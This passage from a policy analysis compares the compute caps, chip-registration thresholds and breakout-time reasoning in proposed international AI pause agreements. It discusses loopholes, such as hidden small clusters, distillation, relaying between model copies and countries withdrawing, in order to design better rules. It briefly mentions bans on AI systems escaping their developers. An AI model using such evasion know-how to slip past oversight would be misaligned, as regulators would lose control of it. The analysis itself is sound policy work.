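Some people who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence object to the cap for a different reason. They expect researchers to learn how to control powerful AI by studying systems more capable than today's and using them as assistants, and a cap below the frontier would prevent both. Scher and colleagues answer that relying on such systems is also a gamble, because early ones may not be capable enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may already be untrustworthy. The disagreement depends on whether there is a range of ability in which AI can do useful safety research and people can still control it. If that range is wide, MIRI's plan would be much too strict.

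### Still too high, or impossible to enforce

A critic who accepts the premises can ask why MIRI doesn't set the limit below 10^24 FLOP, since the brain comparison and the two gambles all leave some chance that a legal run is enough. The agreement would let officials test models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and lower the thresholds if the results were worrying. That helps if ability grows gradually, but not if one new method adds a great deal at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A second invention of that size would let a 10^24 FLOP run match one that now takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B.

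There is also the risk that a country leaves the agreement. By the earlier formula, a data centre with the power of 700,000 H100s, like the one at New Carlisle, would reach the cap in

10^24 ÷ (700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3,600 seconds,

or one hour. The chips would still exist, and others would have little time to react. Scher and colleagues consider the alternative of dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep the plan politically possible and to preserve the safe use of existing models, and they admit that they may not have struck the best balance.

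A lower limit would make hidden runs harder to find. MIRI says a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but it gave this little weight when choosing its figures. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by considering each part of enforcement separately. Officials can keep tracking new chips and watching declared data centres at almost any threshold, at some cost. As the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first, because smaller facilities look more like other buildings and there are more buildings to check.

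Another commenter on MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours for around $55, at $2 an hour. The commenter argues that no inspectorate could police this, so the plan should not depend on policing it. Barnett likewise writes that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

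This is a fair objection to relying on compute alone, but it does not favour a different cap. If the true requirement is 10^20 FLOP, caps of 10^24 and 10^27 both fail. The choice between them matters only if the requirement is high enough for inspectors to enforce a cap, and then the lower one is safer. The objection does show that MIRI needs its restrictions on research more than any particular number, since they are supposed to keep the requirement from falling that far. Those restrictions are also the part of the plan that inspectors would find hardest to verify.

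### No revision in 2026

MIRI has not changed its numbers this year. Its May 2026 summary repeats all three. The conference version of the agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in July, keeps 10^24 and 10^22 and gives the same reasons.

In August, Barnett described the plan without giving a figure for the cap. He said governments would have to lower the cap if developers could train a dangerous model beneath it. He still treated existing systems as safe enough to keep in use.

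MIRI allowed one to two years for negotiations, and the first year is nearly over. At the slow rate of improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2027 would be equivalent to about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. Negotiators would have to start with a cap of about 10^23 FLOP to keep it as far below those two models as it was in 2025.

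## Limits on the speed of computation

ControlAI and Aguirre set thresholds for computing speed, at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, as well as for training compute. The two lower thresholds apply to the combined peak speed of all the chips in a data centre or cluster. Aguirre's 10^20 threshold applies to a single AI system while it produces its outputs.

A data centre's total speed can be much higher than the speed at which it runs any one task. One with 100,000 H100s can reach 10^20 FLOP/s. If all its chips work together on one problem, that problem runs at the full speed. If they serve a million customers separately, each customer's copy of the model runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s, a millionth of the total.

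The figures are easy to confuse because they share a unit. President Biden's order used 10^20 FLOP/s as a reporting threshold for computing clusters, and Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite it as a figure for cluster capacity. Aguirre's cap is the same number but applies to individual systems, so a data centre far above Biden's threshold could contain no system near the cap.

### Facility limits in chips

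ControlAI's proposed compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres "operating above 10^17 FLOP/s". Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* asks for extra verification of fast-connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The table converts both figures, and Aguirre's cap on systems, into numbers of chips.

| Limit | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits | B200s at 16 bits | Electricity for the H100s at 16 bits |
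|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.13 MW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 1.3 MW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 130 MW |

The electricity column assumes about 1.3 kW per chip, based on Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 (310 GWh over 246 million H100-hours).

ControlAI's threshold is only about six times MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored facilities. ControlAI doesn't specify a number format, so a data centre with 60 H100s is under the threshold at 16 bits and over it at 8. "Operating above" could also refer to the speed the chips actually reach, which would raise the limit to 250 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. It is also unclear whether a cloud company with ten sites of 60 chips each needs a licence.

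Aguirre's rule is clearer, because it depends on what the cluster can do. It covers only chips with fast connections to each other, since chips training a large model together must constantly exchange data. He does not say how fast the connections must be, whereas Biden's order set the line at 100 gigabits per second between machines in one data centre.

*Keep the Future Human* describes several ways hardware could make these clusters depend on their remote "governor". The governor could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, after which the chips stop until it renews the licence. Each chip could also carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips, but the hardware could require signatures from, say, three governors out of five, so that no single company or government controls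 it.

### How long a training run takes at each speed

Dividing a training total by a speed gives the shortest time in which hardware of that speed could complete the run.

| Speed | Training total | At full speed | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s (ControlAI's compute licence) | 10^25 FLOP (ControlAI's training licence) | 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre's extra verification) | 10^25 FLOP (Aguirre's registration) | 10^7 seconds, or 116 days | 289 days |
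| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's training cap) | 10^9 seconds, or 32 years | 79 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre's cap on systems) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^7 seconds, or 116 days | 289 days |

Aguirre chose at least one of his pairs of compute and speed thresholds with training time in mind. He would require companies to report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and he notes that a cluster running at that speed would take several months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The exact figure is about 116 days, close to the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training reportedly took. His two caps have the same ratio, though he does not say that he derived one from the other.

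The last row does not describe a legal limit on training, because Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies only when a model is producing outputs. A company could train on a faster cluster, such as the 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s data centre at New Carlisle.

The ratios show how well each plan's hardware rule supports its training rule. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster just too slow to require extra verification would need 79 years to break the training cap, so the hardware rule protects the cap well. The rule is weaker at enforcing registration, because the same cluster could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. That weakness matters less, because failing to register a legal run is a minor offence compared with carrying out a forbidden one.

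ControlAI leaves a much wider margin. An unlicensed data centre would need about eight years to train a model large enough to require a training licence, and its chips would be obsolete by then. If the compute licence existed only to catch developers who avoid the training licence, a threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s might be enough. ControlAI's lower threshold makes more sense alongside its bans on dangerous capabilities in models of any size. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in 87 days, while a hundred would need 2.4 years. ControlAI does not explain why it chose its threshold.

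### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long it would take someone who starts cheating on an agreement to get what it forbids. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI paper, applies it to the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement.

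A government that has chosen a breakout time can work out how much unmonitored hardware to tolerate:

speed limit = forbidden training total ÷ (breakout time × utilisation)

For a total of 10^25 FLOP and 40 percent utilisation, a breakout time of one year implies a speed limit of 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 790 H100s. The limit falls to about 400 H100s for two years and 260 for three.

ControlAI's briefs do not derive its speed figure this way. They use the word "breakout" only in "environmental breakout", the ban on AI systems that escape the place where their developer runs them. The ControlAI brief for the British government uses the same figure and also does not explain its origin.

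The figure would still suit a plan based on breakout time. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay posted in September 2026, recommends a target of at least two to three years. The target is meant to secure one real year, because governments react slowly, with a margin because AI progress is much harder to predict than uranium enrichment. At 40 percent utilisation, ControlAI's threshold gives 7.9 years. In the worst case, with 8-bit arithmetic and chips at full speed, it gives 1.6 years, which is below the target but above the one-year minimum.

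These times assume that a cheater trains a new model from scratch, but a sensible cheater would start from the best model available. A hundred H100s could add 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model in 29 days. *AI Breakout Time* therefore argues that limits on chips and on models have to be set together. A pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and some number of chips per owner might have the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's Fable 5 and twice as many chips. The author would prefer to destroy the weights of the strongest current models. That would be much harder to negotiate than any speed limit, and it would not affect models whose weights are already public.

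A licence threshold also does not slow down a licensed facility. New Carlisle could perform 10^25 FLOP in ten hours. Inspectors and whoever can switch off the chips restrain a company or government that controls such a site, so its breakout time depends on how quickly they notice a violation.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for a pause between two rivals. In its main example, the rival that is behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating at the start of the pause. If it has as much compute as the leader and is still only six months behind, it needs 4.4 months. The monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to this catch-up time, so the second case needs about 2.7 times as much. The model also allows for compute growing during the pause. In every variant where catching up takes any time at all, it takes less time after 24 months than at the start.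 If monitoring costs half as much as assumed, an agreement can begin with a catch-up time as short as 3.45 months, which makes one possible in the second case.

So the total speed of legal facilities matters, but neither ControlAI nor Aguirre gives a figure for it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the same objection to Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause software progress but build up massive amounts of compute. The extra chips might help safety research, but if the deal collapsed, they would also make the race that followed much faster.

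In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI's leaders, Leahy and Alfour, oppose an American ban on new data centres because companies could build abroad or spend the money on better algorithms, and because a ban would weaken the United States. They prefer international agreements with thresholds that take effect once enough countries have joined. They also suggest export controls on countries that build data centres "above a certain level", which they do not specify. The objection that companies could build abroad also applies, though less strongly, to a compute licence that only one country adopts.

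### Aguirre's cap on a running system

A developer that obeys every limit on training can still run the finished model very fast, or run a huge number of copies at once. In *Close the Gates*, the earlier version of his essay, Aguirre (2023) worried that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. Many copies are also dangerous because, if a model is good at AI research, more copies would let its owner do more research and speed up the runaway that Aguirre fears.

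To see what 10^20 FLOP/s allows, take Kimi K2 again. Producing a token takes two operations for each of the 32 billion parameters in use, or 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A copy that writes 50 tokens per second, about 15 times as fast as a person speaks, performs 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Chips that run models often spend most of their time waiting for memory. If they reach a tenth of their peak speed (an assumption), each copy needs 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s of hardware, and the cap allows

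10^20 ÷ (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 3 million copies.

A company could still run 300,000 copies of a model ten times larger. No AI company has close to that many human researchers, so the cap would limit a company only after it had an enormous artificial workforce.

The cap does even less to limit the speed of a single copy. At 10,000 tokens per second, a copy of Kimi K2 would write 3,000 times as fast as a person speaks and need about 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s of hardware, or 1/16,000 of the cap. Today's hardware may not be able to run a model this large that fast, but Aguirre's rule would permit it.

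Aguirre's 2024 cap was much stricter, at 10^16 FLOP/s, or about ten H100s. On the same assumptions, it would have allowed about 300 ordinary copies of Kimi K2 or one very fast one. By Carlsmith's rough figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, the old cap equals the computing speed of ten brains and the 2025 cap equals that of 100,000. Aguirre does not explain why he raised this cap so much more than the training cap, but he may have wanted to avoid restricting products that companies already sold. The 2025 version limits very large groups of AI systems but hardly limits the speed of any one of them.

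### What counts as one system

Whether 3 million copies break the cap depends on whether they form one system. Aguirre determines this with a "compute causal graph", the set of all computations that could have changed a given output. He defines the "inference compute rate" as the compute used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output.

Under this definition, a chatbot company can serve many customers without exceeding the limit. When one customer asks for a recipe and another for help with a tax form, neither conversation can affect the other, so each counts separately at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If a million copies of a model divide a research project and read each other's results, a change in one copy's work could change the final answer, so their speeds are added together.

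As a shortcut, Aguirre approximates the rate of a single network running steadily as the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. An inspector who applied this to a popular chatbot holding ten million simultaneous conversations would get about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, three times the cap, although no single conversation comes near it. The definition counts only the computation the chips perform, so at 10 percent utilisation the shortcut, which uses their full capacity, gives a rate ten times as high. Aguirre probably meant the shortcut for a model that does one job at a time, but a law would have to specify that.

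The definition also has gaps. It averages over the time between outputs, so a system that delivers one report an hour could run at 10^21 FLOP/s for six minutes, wait for the remaining 54, and stay at the cap. Legislators could fix this by averaging over a few seconds instead. The causal graph ends wherever a human makes a "significant change" to the input, so a company could have employees relay messages between two groups of copies with slight edits, then argue that the edits were significant.

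A more serious problem is checking whether copies are independent. Aguirre puts the burden on the company by counting computations as connected unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. He would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic certificate of FLOP and FLOP/s to every output. But he also says that oversight could be limited to telemetry, with no access to data or models. Telemetry can show how hard the chips are working, but it is much less likely to show whether two copies are cooperating, because copies exchanging 50 tokens of text per second would send only about 200 bytes per second, far less than ordinary network traffic.

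Lists of permitted connections between chips have the same weakness. They can break up a training cluster, because training needs very fast links, but copies of a model that only send each other text can exchange it through any ordinary computer. An inspector would have to read some of the messages or the software that manages the copies, which is more intrusive than Aguirre suggests.

### How many data centres, and which

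Neither ControlAI nor Aguirre counts the facilities their rules would cover. A rough estimate is possible if data centre sizes follow the same pattern as city sizes in many countries, where the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on. If the largest data centre has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, like New Carlisle, the number of data centres above a threshold is 700,000 divided by the threshold in H100s.

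| Facility speed | Estimated number of facilities worldwide |
|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 7,000 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 700 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 7 |

These facilities would hold about 6.6 million H100s in total, which is probably less than the real total, so the true numbers may be higher. The pattern is only an assumption. It probably gives too low an estimate for the largest facilities, because several companies have been building sites of similar size.

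Even so, ControlAI's compute licence would be much harder to administer than its training licence, because it would cover thousands of data centres instead of a few dozen training runs a year. Many of the data centres would belong to universities, banks, hospitals and small cloud companies. The briefs also do not restrict the rule to AI chips. Three hundred RTX 4090 graphics cards, at 330 TFLOP/s each, reach about 10^17 FLOP/s, so an animation studio might need a licence for the computers that render its films.

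Ordinary AI services would fall under the rule. On the assumptions used for Kimi K2, 100 H100s can handle about 3,000 conversations at once, a capacity that a large bank's customer service might need. ControlAI could reply that the same chips can train models, and that an inspector cannot tell from their speed whether they are training models or running services. An exemption for services would be easy to abuse. ControlAI's conditions for data centres, which are to track hardware and check customers, are also fairly light, particularly for a hospital with no outside customers. The main burden would be the wait for approval, and a regulator could remove most of it by approving small sites automatically.

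Aguirre claims that his scheme would place requirements on only a few major companies. That may be true of the chipmakers that would have to change their hardware, but hundreds of clusters would still need a governor's permission to keep running. His condition about fast connections does reduce the burden on ordinary services. The weights of a model like Kimi K2 take up about a terabyte and fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so a company can serve millions of people from many small groups of chips without fast links between the groups. Such a service would stay below 10^18 FLOP/s per cluster however large it became. Its owner could not use the same chips at night for a large training run, which is the kind of use the rule is supposed to control.

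## Chip counts above which a cluster must be registered

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips in it, but can't examine a calculation that finished last month. All that remains of a training run is a file of weights, which could be anywhere. The chips still limit what could have happened. If 1,000 H100s have stood in a building for a year, their owner can't have performed more than

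1,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

on them, even in 8-bit format with every chip at full speed.

Hardware is also easier to track than software because so few companies make it, so MIRI would control AI development mainly through chips. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, since both are scarce and hard to produce. His plan depends on chips having built-in security features, like those that make a stolen phone useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would move chips to places that inspectors can visit, so they need to decide how small a cluster must be to be exempt.

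### MIRI's line at 16 H100-equivalents

The draft treaty's rule applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Chips count as one cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the connections between separate machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres;
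- they work on tasks together over a network.

Under the draft, two university groups with 12 H100s each on different floors of one building would have a covered cluster, even if they had never connected their machines. The draft is unclear about clusters of exactly 16 chips, because its definition covers those "greater than 16" but its exemption is for those with "less than 16". Many owners would have exactly 16, in two servers, because H100s often come in servers of eight.

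Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers and connections. They would update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. Most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are and install monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move to a larger site, and their owners would use them remotely. The draft forbids breaking up a cluster to get below the threshold. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certify its destruction.

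Monitoring at the declared sites is continuous. Inspectors can use tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to check the declarations. Their main task is to distinguish running an old model from training a new one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so the technical body may also restrict those connections. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

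Owners below the threshold can keep their chips anywhere without declaring them, as long as they don't combine them with other people's chips, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for forbidden training. They can run any existing model. Under the earlier assumptions about Kimi K2, 16 H100s can handle about 500 conversations at once, so the exemption would let a small business run its own AI service privately.

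Replacing old chips might be harder. Under another article, officials will track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. Read literally, this would prevent anyone from buying a new H100 for a small private cluster. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they also ask governments to watch sales for signs that someone is assembling a covered cluster.

### Eight chips in the book

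In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that monitoring might start above eight of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs) of 2024. A page on the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, specifies H100 GPUs and puts the price of nine at $270,000 or more. The type of chip matters because NVIDIA also announced the B200 in 2024, and eight B200s are about as fast as 20 H100s.

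The treaty on the same website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, as does MIRI's later draft. According to a note, this is twice the book's "clearly-safe" limit but probably still safe for some time. The note doesn't explain the change, but enforcement is a likely reason, since Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They also say the limit might have to fall to eight.

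The book's website argues that the limit should be low because a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. But this argument would support a limit of one chip just as well as a limit of eight. The limit has to depend on what a given number of chips can do and whether officials can find them.

### One week to the lower threshold, two years to the cap

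Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, 16 H100s perform

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would require approval, in 625,000 seconds, or about a week. They take a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Eight chips take twice as long in each case. With 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilisation, 16 chips take 24 days to reach the approval level and 6.6 years to reach the cap.

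The chip limit therefore protects the cap fairly well but does almost nothing to enforce the approval threshold. In one year, the owner of an unregistered cluster could illegally do 50 unapproved runs of 10^22 FLOP, or one of 5 × 10^23, without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this and think training on such a small scale probably poses minimal risk.

MIRI bets that 10^22 FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence, even with secretly improved methods. But 16 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP, or several times that, before anyone finds them. This gap matters more than MIRI suggests, because someone secretly improving methods would presumably not ask for approval, so the bet has to hold for the larger amount.

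A lower chip limit can't close this gap. To make a run of 10^22 FLOP take two years, the limit would have to be 0.16 H100-equivalents, about half the speed of one RTX 4090 gaming card.

### Finding small clusters

MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. It adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it. The table shows Scher and colleagues' proposed schedule for registering clusters, with the domestic methods they consider most useful at each size.

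| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Most useful methods include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 | satellite images, sales records |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 | satellite images, sales records |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 | sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 | inspections, interviews, sting operations |
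| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | year 2 | compulsory reports, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never | none |

This schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days for every covered cluster. The difference matters for clusters just under 100 chips, which could reach MIRI's cap in about four months, while the schedule allows up to two years to register them. Officials would do better to keep the 120-day deadline for owners' own reports and use the longer period only to search for owners who haven't reported.

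Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 21 kW, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars, so neither satellite images nor electricity use would reveal them. Officials would have to rely on paperwork and informants. Sales records help less with smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 6,000 clusters of 16.

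A hidden cluster of 16 chips is not very dangerous with current methods. Many such clusters working together would be dangerous, so the draft also restricts research into training models across scattered sites.

### Who would have to register

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. One such laboratory could stay below the limit, but a university that keeps several laboratories' chips in one building would exceed it.

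The rough pattern used earlier to estimate the number of data centres can be extended to smaller clusters. If the largest has 700,000 H100s, then 700,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 44,000 sites are above MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, compared with 7,000 above 100 chips. The extra 37,000 sites would hold about 1.3 million H100s, or 16 percent of the chips at all 44,000 sites. This is only a guess, since small clusters may not follow the pattern. If they do, lowering the threshold from 100 chips to 16 would mean registering about six times as many sites to cover a fairly small additional share of the hardware.

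Many of the extra sites would belong to universities and small firms. A company that rents chips in the cloud would not have to register anything, but a firm with three H100 servers in its basement would have to move them. Such a move would be a serious problem for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines. The draft would vary its checks by how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security, but not by medical privacy. It does, however, protect personal health information in the training data that officials review.

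Gaming cards can also reach the limit. An RTX 4090 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 48 of them are enough. At their 2022 launch price of about $1,600 each, they cost about $77,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. The draft counts hardware that wasn't designed for AI if people can effectively repurpose it, so a gaming café with 50 of these cards might have to register.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that some gaming cards suit compute-intensive work and could replace data-centre chips, which is a reason to include them. But they have less memory and slower connections, so 48 of them are much worse than 16 H100s for training a large model. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt gaming cards.

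As chips get faster, an owner can keep fewer of them without registering. A B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so only six fit under the limit. A laboratory that replaced two legal H100 servers with one server of eight B200s would have to register it, because the new server counts as 20 H100s. If each later generation were also 2.5 times as fast, the limit would allow two chips of the next generation and one of the generation after that. The price of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $170,000 after three years, and more small organisations could afford one.

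That blog post defends the chip rules in Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. It compares them to the American rules on addictive medicines, which most people barely notice even though factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. Critics reply that AI chips have so many ordinary uses that nobody can police them without watching the people who use them. The medicine comparison works better for Plan A, which mainly affects chipmakers and large data centres, than for a rule that covers 44,000 sites. But MIRI's exemption for small clusters answers part of the criticism, because nobody would monitor owners below the threshold.

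The post also argues that ordinary devices pose little danger, because the largest training run on scattered chips has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. This is less reassuring under MIRI's limits. If the leading model is Grok 4, 0.1 percent is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's cap on training and 50 times its approval threshold.

### The case for 64 chips

One reader of MIRI's announcement argued that 16 chips is too strict. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need

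5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years,

to repeat it. The reader allowed for methods ten times better than today's, which cuts the time to 200 years, and thought 50 years would be long enough. This gives a limit of 16 × 200 ÷ 50 = 64 chips.

One of the treaty's authors replied that the disagreement arises mainly because MIRI wants to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26. The author also said the calculation should use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. At that speed, 64 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in six months.

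The reply is right, but it makes the case for 16 chips depend almost entirely on the case for 10^24 FLOP, so someone who accepts a higher cap should also accept a higher chip limit. The reader's tenfold allowance for better methods is too small, because at a threefold yearly gain, methods would improve that much in about two years. Sixty-four chips would provide a 50-year margin only if a ban on research kept methods from improving much further.

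### Chip tracking in the other plans

Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI specifies a chip count. ControlAI's compute licence would require data centres to track their hardware, but its threshold is a computing speed, equal to that of about 100 H100s at 16 bits. PauseAI's numerical limits apply to models and training runs. The paper on a "Compute Pause Button" cites 10^20 FLOP/s as a cluster capacity, about 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

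If the aim is for the largest unregistered cluster to take two years to break the training cap, MIRI's method gives a chip limit for the other plans too. The limit rises in proportion to the cap:

| Training cap | Largest unregistered cluster |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 16 H100s |
| 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI) | 160 H100s |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 16,000 H100s |

PauseAI could therefore enforce its cap by registering far fewer sites than MIRI, perhaps 4,400 by the rough pattern above. But no chip register could enforce PauseAI's approval rule, which could start at models of one billion parameters. Training one takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in three weeks. PauseAI also wants the agency to approve every deployment, but the agency would then discover an unapproved model only once its owner released it.

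## What counts towards the total: fine-tuning, distillation, and split or combined runs

Even if inspectors could log every operation on every registered chip, someone would still have to decide which operations belong to which model. Suppose a developer spends 10^23 FLOP training a small model on text written by a larger one, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer could honestly report 10^23 FLOP or, by including the larger model's training, about 5 × 10^25. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, like MIRI's, would allow the small model only if the larger model's training didn't count.

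### Compute outside the final run

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final main run. Before that run, companies experiment at various scales, test which ideas work, train models they never release, and generate synthetic data (training text written by a model), according to Denain and Wu in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If final runs take less than half of research and development compute, a rule that counted everything would at least double a typical total.

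Fine-tuning, which happens after the main training run, used to need little compute. But Epoch AI estimates, with uncertainty, that the reinforcement learning stage of Grok 4 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice as much as all of GPT-4's training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats fine-tuning as one of four gaps in laws based on compute. The others are reusing an existing model to train a new one, enlarging a trained model instead of training one from scratch, and inference. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 FLOP threshold.

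Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", is the hardest case. In the simplest version, which *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes, a developer replaces the existing answers to a set of questions with the teacher's and trains the student to reproduce them. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* divides the compute behind a student into training the student, training the teacher, and generating the teacher's outputs. Current policies typically count only the student's training.

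DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities, although its training took only 3 percent of the teacher's compute budget. A cap that excluded the teacher's training would count only that 3 percent.

### Aguirre's causal graph

The accounting method in *Keep the Future Human* is the most thorough in any of the four groups' plans. It uses the same compute causal graph that decides what counts as one system under Aguirre's speed limit. He starts from an output, such as an answer to a question, and works backwards:

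1. List every computation that could have changed the answer. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. In doubtful cases, assume that the computation mattered.
2. If any of the inputs came from another AI model, add the computations behind that model and its output.
3. Repeat this for every earlier model, and stop wherever a human has significantly changed the input.
4. Add up the operations.

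Aguirre calls the total for a neural network its Training Compute and the total for a single answer its Output Compute, which includes the Training Compute of every network that contributed to the answer.

For a model trained once on human-written text, Training Compute is the usual published figure. For a fine-tuned model, it includes the compute used to train the original model, prepare the fine-tuning data, and do the fine-tuning. For a distilled model, it includes the training of both student and teacher. The earlier compute counts even if another developer used it.

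Aguirre excludes trials that a developer discards "on the basis of human judgment". Suppose a company trains 100 versions of a model with 10^25 FLOP each and keeps the best. If an employee chooses it, the model's Training Compute is 10^25 FLOP. If a program chooses it, the total is 10^27 FLOP, which is the cap, because every trial could have changed the result. The weights would be the same either way. This distinction matters more now that companies give AI agents many of the experiments that people used to run.

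There is a reasonable case for not counting discarded trials. Each trial is a model in its own right, so the cap already applies to it, and more careful testing does not by itself make the final model more dangerous. But developers learn from failed trials, so a company that has run a hundred of them will train its next model better. That knowledge is a form of algorithmic progress, which a count of one model's FLOP cannot measure.

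The recursion causes a bigger problem. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, and a web page that reproduces an answer from Grok 4 word for word brings Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP with it. Suppose a new model's training text contains unedited passages from Grok 4, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4. If none of their training overlapped, the new model inherits

(5 + 4.6 + 1.5 + 0.64 + 0.21) × 10^26 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

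before its own training has begun. A student with a laptop could break Aguirre's cap this way. He surely doesn't intend that, and a rule that ignored AI-written text below, say, 1 percent of the training data would prevent it. But the right percentage is hard to choose, because developers can select the most useful passages and a small amount of good text may teach a model a great deal.

### A graph that stops in September 2021

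A separate proposal from 2023 would also limit the size of the compute graph. Like the MAGIC scheme, it has a Frontier Threshold for oversight and a Horizon Threshold for prohibition, but it gives no figures for either.

The count covers a run's whole history, back to before September 2021. It includes any model the developer fine-tunes and any model that may have written part of the training data. The same rule applies to each of those models in turn, as in Aguirre's method, except that a human edit does not end the chain.

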